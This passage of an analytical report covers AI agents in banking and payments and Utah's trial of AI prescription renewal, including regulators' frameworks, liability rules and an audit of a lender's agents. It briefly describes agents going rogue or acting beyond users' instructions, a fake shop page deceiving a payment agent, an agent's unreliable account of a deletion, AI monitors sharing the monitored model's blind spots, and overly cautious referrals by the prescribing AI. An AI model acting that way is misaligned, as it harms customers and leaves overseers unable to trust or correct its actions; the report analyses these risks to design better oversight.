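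This argument could justify almost any restriction if the imagined loss were large enough. It works best for measures that are cheap and useful for other reasons. Narrow credentials and separate test systems also protect a bank against hackers, dishonest employees and ordinary mistakes, so they would be worth having even if no bank's agent ever behaved like OpenAI's.

The case for holding back from newer models is weaker. One of Reuters' sources said the event had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest ones. But an older model may make more mistakes in everyday work, and a hacking test that mostly involved an unreleased model is little evidence of which commercial model is safer for writing credit memos. A bank could learn more by running an older and a newer model on its own past cases, without access to live systems, and counting the errors.

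## How US bank supervisors treat AI agents

US bank supervisors published very little about AI agents before November 2026, so banks that tightened their controls earlier that year had few official documents to use. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, left agents out of its guidance on models. In November, it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing agents. Neither document is binding on banks, and the firmest requirements come from older laws, including one that entitles people to an accurate reason when a lender denies them credit.

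### Model risk management and why agents fit it badly

Banks use models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as the chance that a borrower will default. If a model is wrong, or staff use it for a purpose it does not suit, the bank may lose money or treat customers unfairly. Model risk management is the set of checks that banks use to prevent this.

Suppose a credit-scoring model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default within a year. Before the bank relies on the model, someone who did not build it checks whether its theory and data make sense. A year later, the bank compares the forecast with what happened. If 6% of the borrowers defaulted, the bank corrects the model or stops using it.

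The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued general guidance on these checks in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, announced the new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

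The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, a category that would include a program like Knight Capital's order router. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without reviewing the software that moves its money, although its general duty to operate safely would still apply.

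There are good reasons to treat agents separately. A validator can compare a forecast default rate of 3% with the actual rate, but an agent that investigates a suspicious payment produces a series of searches, judgements and messages, with no single number to check. Testing each step on its own is not enough, because errors accumulate over a task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes only about 82% of its tasks without an error, if the errors are independent.

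Agents also change more often than a typical credit-scoring model, and a supplier may update the underlying model between annual reviews. The OCC's November framework allows for this. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some principles of model risk management are still useful for agents, but a bank may need to adapt how often it runs checks and how independent the checkers are.

The exclusion was therefore defensible, but it left banks without specific guidance for more than six months. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that every existing part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit, has to fill the gap. It also proposes a good practical test, which is whether a bank could immediately name a person, rather than a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

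### How financial firms use agents

Many firms adopted AI agents without waiting for guidance. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) published a consultation report proposing 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. According to a Reuters story in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, the report cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI. That figure includes the 29% who were running pilots and the 23% who had gone further.

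The headline figure of 52% could easily mislead, because a firm that lets one agent sort customer emails in a trial counts the same as one that lets agents block payments all day. The survey figures also count respondents rather than tasks or transactions, so they cannot supply the measure of agent use needed to calculate an incident rate.

Firms use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) counts a system as agentic AI only if it plans and reasons. This makes its definition narrower than that of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

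The FSB worries mainly about speed and oversight. It warns that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", and that an agent may do something the firm did not intend before staff notice or can intervene. Its proposals include clear limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount.

An approval threshold for single transactions is useful, but it needs to be paired with a limit on their total, and the payment system should enforce both. If an agent needs approval only for payments above $10,000, it can still send a thousand mistaken payments of $9,000. Knight Capital's losses built up in a similar way, through millions of small trades.

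The FSB also suggests that firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is helpful for access rights, since a firm already decides what a new employee can open and cancels that access when the employee leaves. It is less helpful for estimating risk, because a hundred employees will usually make different mistakes, whereas a hundred copies of one agent may all misread the same form.

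Human review also becomes impractical when agents handle very large volumes. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that these limits shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight. Using a second AI system to monitor the first could help a great deal. If an agent makes a harmful error in one payment out of 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, only one payment in 10,000 goes through with an error. But if both systems use the same model, they may misread the same invoice in the same way, and the monitor will then catch far fewer errors than its test results suggest. The monitor should therefore only supplement hard limits.

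FINRA has given brokers similar advice. Its 2026 oversight report was the first to treat AI agents as a distinct subject of supervision, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), a paper by practitioners who built agents for a consumer lender. FINRA's suggestions include guardrails that restrict what an agent can do or decide. FINRA also holds that firms remain responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. Guda and colleagues describe the guardrails as a required "consideration", a weaker demand than the specific controls in the market access rule.

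### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework called *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). The name is misleading because the agency, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" for everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

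The framework is a resource for examiners, the staff who inspect banks' finances and controls. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks still have a strong reason to read it, because it shows what an examiner might ask.

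The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The table applies each pillar to an imagined agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What a bank might show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | It may pay invoices from approved suppliers but may not add a supplier |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | The bank may be unable to recover a mistaken payment |
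| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system rejects anything above a daily total |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named manager receives a daily list of payments and exceptions |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can disconnect the agent and pay invoices by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Auditors regularly submit invoices with known errors |

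Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may review an agent's purpose again after any material change, which would include a supplier replacing the model. Monitoring may also cover rare but serious errors, in addition to average performance. An agent that pays 9,999 invoices correctly and then sends $5 million to the wrong account is 99.99% accurate, so a report showing only the average would make it look excellent.

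The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An agent that sends a payment twice poses an operational risk, while one that approves loans borrowers cannot repay poses a credit risk. This approach lets a bank rely on experienced people who already manage these risks, without needing a new department that knows about AI but not about lending.

Assessing each agent separately can hide a shared weakness. Five departments might each run an agent of moderate risk, using the same supplier's model. A bad update to that model could make all five agents fail at once, even though no department had listed a serious risk. Under the framework, banks may report such concentrations internally, but the OCC does not require them to add up their AI risks. A bank with many agents should probably do so anyway, starting with a list of which agents depend on which supplier.

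### A memo agent and a payment agent

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank can also consider human oversight and how much agency it gives the system.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster list nine factors that a bank could consider when classifying a use. The table applies six of them to two hypothetical agents. One drafts credit memos, which summarise the case for and against a loan, and the other releases payments.

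| Factor | Agent that drafts credit memos | Agent that releases payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequence of an error | A loan officer may rely on a misleading memo | Money goes to the wrong person |
| Reversibility | The officer can correct the draft before the bank lends | The bank may never recover the money |
| Autonomy | Assistant | Semi-autonomous, within set limits |
| Permission scope | Reads the borrower's file and writes a document | Sends instructions to the payment system |
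| Data sensitivity | Very high, since the file holds the borrower's full finances | Lower, if the agent sees only invoices and account numbers |
| Explainability | The officer can check each figure against the file | A log may show the payment but not why the agent made it |

The payment agent belongs in a higher tier than the memo agent because it can cause an irreversible loss before anyone reviews its work. The memo agent handles more sensitive data and may well use a better model, but neither fact outweighs the risk of irreversible loss. The bank might require approval for large payments and test the payment agent more often, while letting the memo agent draft freely.

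A few details could change the order. Suppose the payment agent can only refund up to $50 to the card a customer originally used, with a daily cap of $5,000, while the memo agent works on corporate loans of $20 million and leaves out a borrower's second mortgage. If the loan officer trusts the memo and approves the loan, the bank could lose far more than the payment agent could lose in a year. A bank should therefore assign a tier to each use based on its actual limits, rather than to "payment agents" in general.

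Human oversight is also the easiest factor to overstate. A bank might place its memo agent in a low tier because an officer approves every loan, even if the officers have stopped checking the figures. An examiner could test whether they still check by inserting a few deliberate errors into memos and counting how many the officers find.

### A light approach and its critics

The case for non-binding guidance is that agents are changing quickly and banks' needs differ. A detailed rule written for the agents of early 2026 might already be out of date, and a small bank with one drafting tool does not need the same controls as a bank with hundreds of agents. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly. It also wants banks to adopt the technology, and its spring risk report presented AI as both an opportunity for innovation and a risk, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI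 Defense Tactics* (2026).

Non-binding guidance depends on examiners being able to act when they find a serious weakness, and the OCC and FDIC recently limited when they can do so. In August 2026 the two agencies finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The agencies described the change as a move away from concerns about process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*).

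Most weaknesses in an agent's controls are matters of process and documentation until something goes wrong. An examiner's objection in July 2012 to how Knight installed code would have been a complaint about process, only weeks before the router failed. Still, examiners have limited time, and many banks would welcome fewer complaints about paperwork.

The standards still leave examiners some room to object. A payment agent with no limit on its total spending is clearly a material financial risk, so an examiner should be able to object before it causes a loss. It is harder to object to an agent that wrongly turns down a few hundred loan applicants, because the applicants may suffer while the bank loses very little. The August standards also limit supervisory lookbacks, generally reviews of a bank's past activity. These reviews matter because an agent that has applied the wrong rule for months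 may have affected many customers who do not know it.

The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap the limits on criticising banks, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general had asked Congress for tougher oversight in September. The critics have the better argument about the August standards, since a supervisor that relies on judgement instead of detailed rules needs examiners who can raise a problem early. Letting examiners do so doesn't require making the November framework binding.

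The European Union has chosen binding rules for some of the same systems. Its AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Guda and colleagues explain that providers must build automatic logging into these systems, and firms that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because a 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026.

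### Reconstructing one applicant's outcome

US lenders already have a binding duty that affects how they can use agents. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant its principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from a standard checklist that were not the real ones. The bureau withdrew that statement in 2025, but Regulation B's requirement still applies.

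Guda and colleagues found this kind of duty harder to meet than the security literature had led them to expect. Their agents carried out "know your customer" checks, in which a lender verifies an applicant's identity, for a US consumer credit product. The team had to be able to reconstruct from one case number which factors led to an applicant's outcome and whether the agent had applied the current policy. The literature had prepared them to ask whether an agent had permission to act.

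One agent checked identity documents, another retrieved data from a credit bureau, a third checked which payment policy applied, and a fourth decided whether the applicant needed further verification. A coordinating agent combined their results into a recommendation to pass, refer or reject each case. About four in five cases went through on the same day without human review, and the rest went to a person and took up to a week. The earlier mix of fixed rules and manual work took a median of two to three days.

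A mistake by any one of these agents could make the reason in a refusal letter false. Suppose the second agent retrieves the file of a different person with the same name, and the lender tells the applicant that she has too much debt. The letter would be wrong even if everyone at the lender believed it. To find the error, staff would need to know which file the agent retrieved for that application.

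The system logged its tool calls, but at first nobody could match the logs to individual cases. The team fixed this by changing every tool to require a case number with each call. They also recorded which version of a policy an agent had used. These records have to cover what one agent passes to another, because a log of the final answer alone would not show where a wrong fact came from.

The paper also describes a check that could run before a decision takes effect. The events in each case are numbered in sequence, so if events 1, 2 and 4 are present, the program can detect that event 3 is missing. It also checks for the policy, the tool results and the recorded factors, and sends the case to a person if the record is incomplete. The paper proves that the check works under certain assumptions, including that no agent can bypass the logging system and that no event is filed under the wrong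 case number. A bank would have to test those assumptions because they are the parts most likely to fail in practice.

An internal audit also found that the agents were relying on an outdated policy and kept asking customers for verification that was no longer required. To protect against unauthorised changes, a person had to approve each new policy before the agents could use it, and a delay in approval kept the old rule in force after the lender had replaced it. A simple remedy would be for the system to stop using a policy on its expiry date and send cases to staff until someone approves the new one.

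Auditors also objected that the agents used general service accounts, which gave them far more access than a single identity check required. Nobody had misused this access, but the lender could not justify it. The lender had to show what the agents had done and also what they were unable to do, which logs of past behaviour cannot prove.

None of these failures involved an adversary. The evidence comes from the people who built the system and covers only one deployment, so it is weak evidence of how common such problems are. It is more convincing about what auditors ask for, because the builders report faults in their own work. The gain in speed doesn't show that the agents decided more accurately than the staff they replaced.

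Even a complete record may not explain a decision. It can show that an agent received a credit file, an address and a policy, and gave the address as its reason for rejecting the applicant. But that reason may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's explanation for the deletion. Staff could test it by correcting the address and rerunning the case several times. If the agent still rejects the applicant, the address was probably not decisive. A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by having agents gather and check the evidence and leaving the final decision to a fixed rule that staff can read.

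## When a customer's AI agent uses a bank account

Bank customers have begun to let AI agents from technology companies use their accounts, and in October 2026 several of the largest US banks began blocking them. A bank does not choose such an agent, cannot test it in advance and often cannot tell it apart from the customer. If the agent overspends, the customer who shared the login usually bears the loss under US law. Banks have good reasons to be cautious, but they also stand to lose a lot of money if these agents work well.

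### How an outside agent gets in

The simplest way for a customer to let an agent use her account is to give it her username and password. The agent can then do almost anything she can do online. Most banks require people to log in to their own accounts, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so sharing a login breaks the rules at those banks even if the customer agrees to it. The bank sees a correct password and perhaps some unusual behaviour. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue.

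A data-sharing interface is safer. The customer gives a company permission to receive her account information directly from the bank, which is how budgeting apps such as Quicken already work. The bank knows which company is requesting the data and can cut off its access. Most US banks allow agents this read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with read-only access can spot an expensive subscription but cannot make payments or move money.

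The third route is a payment scheme that issues the agent its own credential, usually a token that stands in for the customer's card number. Visa has launched such a scheme with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as partners, according to the anonymous website State of AI. A token can have a spending limit, and the customer can cancel the token without changing her password.

A bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). One proposed remedy is an "intent mandate", a record of the customer's instructions that the bank or merchant can check the payment against. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* presents a white paper on this approach from an industry coalition and Meta, which has an interest in promoting its own AI assistant.

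### Who pays for the agent's mistake

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a laptop for up to $800 and gives it the login to her checking account. The agent applies the limit only to the laptop, adds a $300 warranty and pays $1,100.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which can be a card, a code or another means of access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021).

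The official interpretation, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is fully liable unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

The fact that an AI agent is not a person probably doesn't help the customer. If the agent is her tool, she made the payment herself. If the company behind the agent made the payment, she gave her password to that company, which counts as a person under Regulation E. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from another law firm, describes this kind of dispute between customer and bank as "largely settled" in the bank's favour, unless the bank ignored a revocation or breached its own security procedures.

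The table applies these rules to four versions of the laptop purchase.

| What happens | Is the payment unauthorised under Regulation E? | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misreads the limit and pays $1,100 | No | The customer, unless the shop gives a refund |
| A fake shop's web page deceives the agent into paying it $800 | Probably not, because the agent still made the payment | The customer |
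| The page tricks the agent into revealing the password, and a thief uses it | Probably | The bank, apart from the customer's capped share |
| The agent pays again after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Yes | The bank |

The two deceptions differ only in who makes the transfer, yet one could cost the customer $800 and the other $50. The outcome in the third row is also open to dispute, because the official interpretation covers a thief who obtained the access device "from the consumer" by fraud, and a bank could argue that this thief obtained it from the customer's agent.

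Banks' lawyers see some risk to banks too. Regulation E requires banks to correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones, and Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. That argument seems weak in the case of the $1,100 laptop, because the bank sent exactly the amount it was told to send.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, is less confident than Goodwin and says the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. Both can be right, because how the rules apply is fairly clear when a customer shares her own password but much less clear when an agent has its own credential. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide transfers is itself a financial institution. An agent company that did both could therefore owe the customer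 some of the duties a bank owes her. The official interpretation also frees consumers from liability for erroneous transfers by a financial institution's employee. A customer's lawyer would have reason to argue that this covers an agent's errors too, though treating software as an employee would be a stretch.

Otherwise, the customer may have a claim against the agent's developer, which is where Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies. That claim will depend heavily on the developer's own terms of service.

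A customer who lets an agent shop is better off using a credit card. If the fake shop never delivers the laptop, she can dispute the charge for non-delivery, even if the agent had authority to pay. Visa added duties for agent platforms in October 2026 but no separate dispute rules, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells dispute-handling software. The $1,100 purchase is harder to contest because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* similarly notes that Regulation E has no category for an agent that was asked to buy something inexpensive and bought something expensive.

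Some banks' terms make customers responsible for what their AI agents do with their money. Wells Fargo updated its online terms to do this in November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting agent losses onto customers. A contract cannot waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank that refused to refund the fourth payment in the table would be breaking the law regardless of its terms.

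### The UK and the EU

UK and EU law puts more of the burden of proof on the bank. If a customer denies authorising a payment, a record that someone used the right password is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But giving a password to an unvetted agent might count as gross negligence, so she could still have to pay.

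Most online payments there also require strong customer authentication, in which the customer confirms her identity in two ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint, and approves a specific amount and payee. The customer would see $1,100 on her phone and could refuse. She would be less likely to catch the fake shop, because the price would match what she expected. But the rule can stop an agent from completing a purchase at all, as Worldpay points out.

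Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This could cover an $800 payment to a fake shop, a loss the customer would probably bear under US law. But the scheme is for people who were deceived, and it is unclear whether it applies when the fraudster deceived only the customer's AI agent.

British banks are also developing agents for their own customers. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were working with the FCA ahead of trials (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The regulator plans to apply the Consumer Duty and its senior managers regime, which makes named executives accountable. A bank will find it much harder to blame a customer for choosing an agent that the bank itself supplied.

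The European Commission proposed further rules in November 2026, but they are not yet law. According to Chargeflow, the draft Digital Fairness Act would require control settings for consumers whose agents make contracts, require disclosure of conflicts of interest, and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Which banks restricted agents, and why

The table shows the restrictions reported in October 2026. It draws on Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Mills, and a Reuters story in Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

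| Firm | Restriction | Stated grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents in its systems until its own protective tools are ready | "Rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, and risk to clients and the bank |
| Citi | No outside agents may log in or make transactions, though some providers keep read-only access | Safeguarding accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops liability protocols | Unsettled liability, and a belief that a person should approve money leaving an account |
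| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | No public explanation in these reports |
| Charles Schwab, a brokerage | Blocks unauthorised agents | Control over authentication and "the experience" |

Bank of America also worries that customers will be unable to trace money an agent has moved. For example, an agent that spreads savings across five accounts could leave a customer unsure which one holds her rent money.

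The OCC's examiner framework neither requires nor forbids such restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it covers outside agents under operational resilience, where a bank's plans may address those that "interact through bank channels". Such a plan might cover thousands of agents calling a bank's phone lines at once, and Mills reports that some agents have already contacted call centres. Albu says regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable.

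### The case against blocking

Besides safety, a bank might have a financial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, and an agent could automatically move a household's spare cash to an account paying between 3.3% and 5%. Albu cites an estimate from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

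That estimate assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, which is unlikely because many customers need the money for bills. But even a fraction of that amount would give banks a strong motive to block even agents that never made a mistake, so the restrictions are poor evidence of how dangerous the agents are.

Moving $10,000 in savings from an account paying 0.1% interest to one paying 4% earns a customer an extra $390 a year. Blocking customers' AI agents makes that extra interest harder to get and favours the banks' own tools. A bank has little reason to offer an agent that recommends a competitor's savings account. The TechRadar opinion article *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* acknowledges the danger but expresses hope that banks will stop short of a full ban.

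The competition argument is weaker against banks that still allow agents read-only access. An agent with that access can find the better account, and the customer can make the transfer herself in a few minutes. But she loses the automatic transfer, which matters because many people never get round to moving their savings.

Agents that move money automatically could also accelerate a bank run if many of them react to the same market signals and shift deposits at once, Suchitra Nair of Deloitte, a consultancy, told Reuters. A daily limit on agents' withdrawals would address this more directly than a ban, but it would also slow down customers with good reason to leave.

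Banks have a strong case for blocking shared logins, since a password gives an agent far more access than it needs to buy a laptop, but a weaker case for refusing every alternative. A separate credential with an $800 limit, enforced by the payment system, would have stopped the $1,100 purchase, though not the payment to the fake shop. Several bank and industry executives told Mills that they needed to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents.

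### What customers have lost so far

The reports behind these restrictions give no figure for customers' losses. Mills's anonymous sources describe agents that attempted actions apparently independent of users' instructions, but they don't describe anyone losing money. A banking source in the Reuters story said banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using shared logins. The blocked transactions would be near misses at most, and some may have been purchases the customer wanted.

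Two firms' public statements suggest that the problem is still small for them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many". He thinks the count is low because few people use agents that way in their financial lives. JPMorgan's thousands of rogue agents suggest that the problem could grow at other firms.

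The low counts may partly reflect poor detection, since an agent using a customer's password can look like the customer. Poor detection also weakens the more alarming reports, because a bank that never saw the customer's instructions can't easily tell that an agent departed from them unless the customer complains. No one has published how many payments outside agents make, and a failure rate can't be calculated without that number.

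Blocking every agent will also prevent banks from finding out how often agents make mistakes. A bank could measure this in a small trial. If it gave 5,000 volunteers' agents their own credentials, each with a total spending limit of $200, it could refund every mistaken payment and lose no more than $1 million.

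## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewal

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a renewal, so the state had to waive some rules for the trial. Under the plan, doctors check every decision at first and only a small sample later. The early results are encouraging, because doctors usually agreed with the AI and the company reports no harm to patients. But doctors were still approving every renewal seven months in, and the trial is far too small to show that the AI would be safe without them.

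### The rules Utah waived

A regulatory sandbox lets a regulator suspend some rules for a limited, monitored trial. The trial can produce evidence that the usual rules prevent anyone from collecting. If only a licensed person may renew a prescription, nobody can test whether software could do it safely, and without that evidence lawmakers have little reason to change the rule. Utah's legislature created a sandbox for AI in 2024. Under the Utah Code (2024), the state can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that lets a company use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it.

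The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, both sides signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to the patient. It will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

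The waiver protecting doctors becomes important later in the trial, when a renewal could go out under the name of a doctor who has never seen the case. Doctors normally have a strong reason to read what they sign, because they could lose their licence. The waiver weakens that reason, so more depends on how carefully Doctronic supervises its own system.

Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue all still apply. Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed with it. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

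### From request to pharmacy

The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it and it is on an approved list. It may not start a new medicine or change a dose. The list in the agreement has 192 entries, including birth control and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives the number of drugs as 190 and also lists injectables and ADHD medicines as excluded.

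Suppose a woman in a rural county is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The AI reads the name and dose and compares them with her records in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription data. It then asks whether the drug is working and what else she takes. It also asks about new side effects, allergies or illnesses, and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. She pays $4, which covers the cost of checking her identity and retrieving her records, according to Medical Economics (2026).

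The AI must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is too complex for its guidelines. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The automatic rules can use only the information the AI has. Drug Topics (2026) reported the objection that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, as a pharmacist can. If the patient's blood pressure has dropped too low and she hasn't noticed, she will give reassuring answers and the rules won't trigger a referral to a doctor.

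### Removing human review in phases

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, and a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

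Other accounts count the reviews by drug class. Medical Economics reports that doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, describes 250 requests and then another 1,000 for each group of medicines. The agreement lists nine classes, so counting by class could mean 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. That would be slower but much safer, because an AI that handles cholesterol drugs well might still make mistakes with blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in phase one after seven months, which the larger number of reviews would help explain.

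Accounts of phase two also differ. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare describes a plan to sample 10% of cases. With 1,000 patients, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum scores. The state must therefore judge when the AI is safe enough for less supervision. Setting minimum scores in advance would make it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

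Reviewers in phase three would catch common mistakes but miss many rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error in one renewal out of 1,000, it would make about ten in 10,000 renewals. A 5% sample of those renewals would have a 60% chance of including none of the errors. Even when reviewers found one, the patient might already have taken the medicine.

In phase one, the AI needs a doctor's approval to renew a prescription. Doctronic's drug list describes it as having authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but the agreement allows that only later, if the state is satisfied. The results published so far are for an AI working with a doctor.

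### How often doctors agreed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new blood tests. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

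The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not accepted, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and the second accepted about six of the other nine. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 91 and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83. The 91% figure is therefore a better measure of how often a single doctor agrees with the AI.

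The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the published summary gave percentages without the number of cases. Even if the reviewers were honest, automation bias could have influenced them because they saw the AI's recommendation before judging it. Independent doctors who did not know the AI's answer would provide a stronger test.

The state had earlier given an even higher figure, saying that the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably came from a study of 500 urgent-care visits that Doctronic included in its application. In the study, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

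Doctors considered 69% of the AI's referrals to them appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The overly cautious referrals made up about 9% of all cases. Utah's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This could save patients time, but it would also change the system that doctors had tested and might eliminate some appropriate referrals. The company should therefore repeat the advance reviews after any substantial change.

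### How many renewals the AI completed

On 22 October the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's account, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

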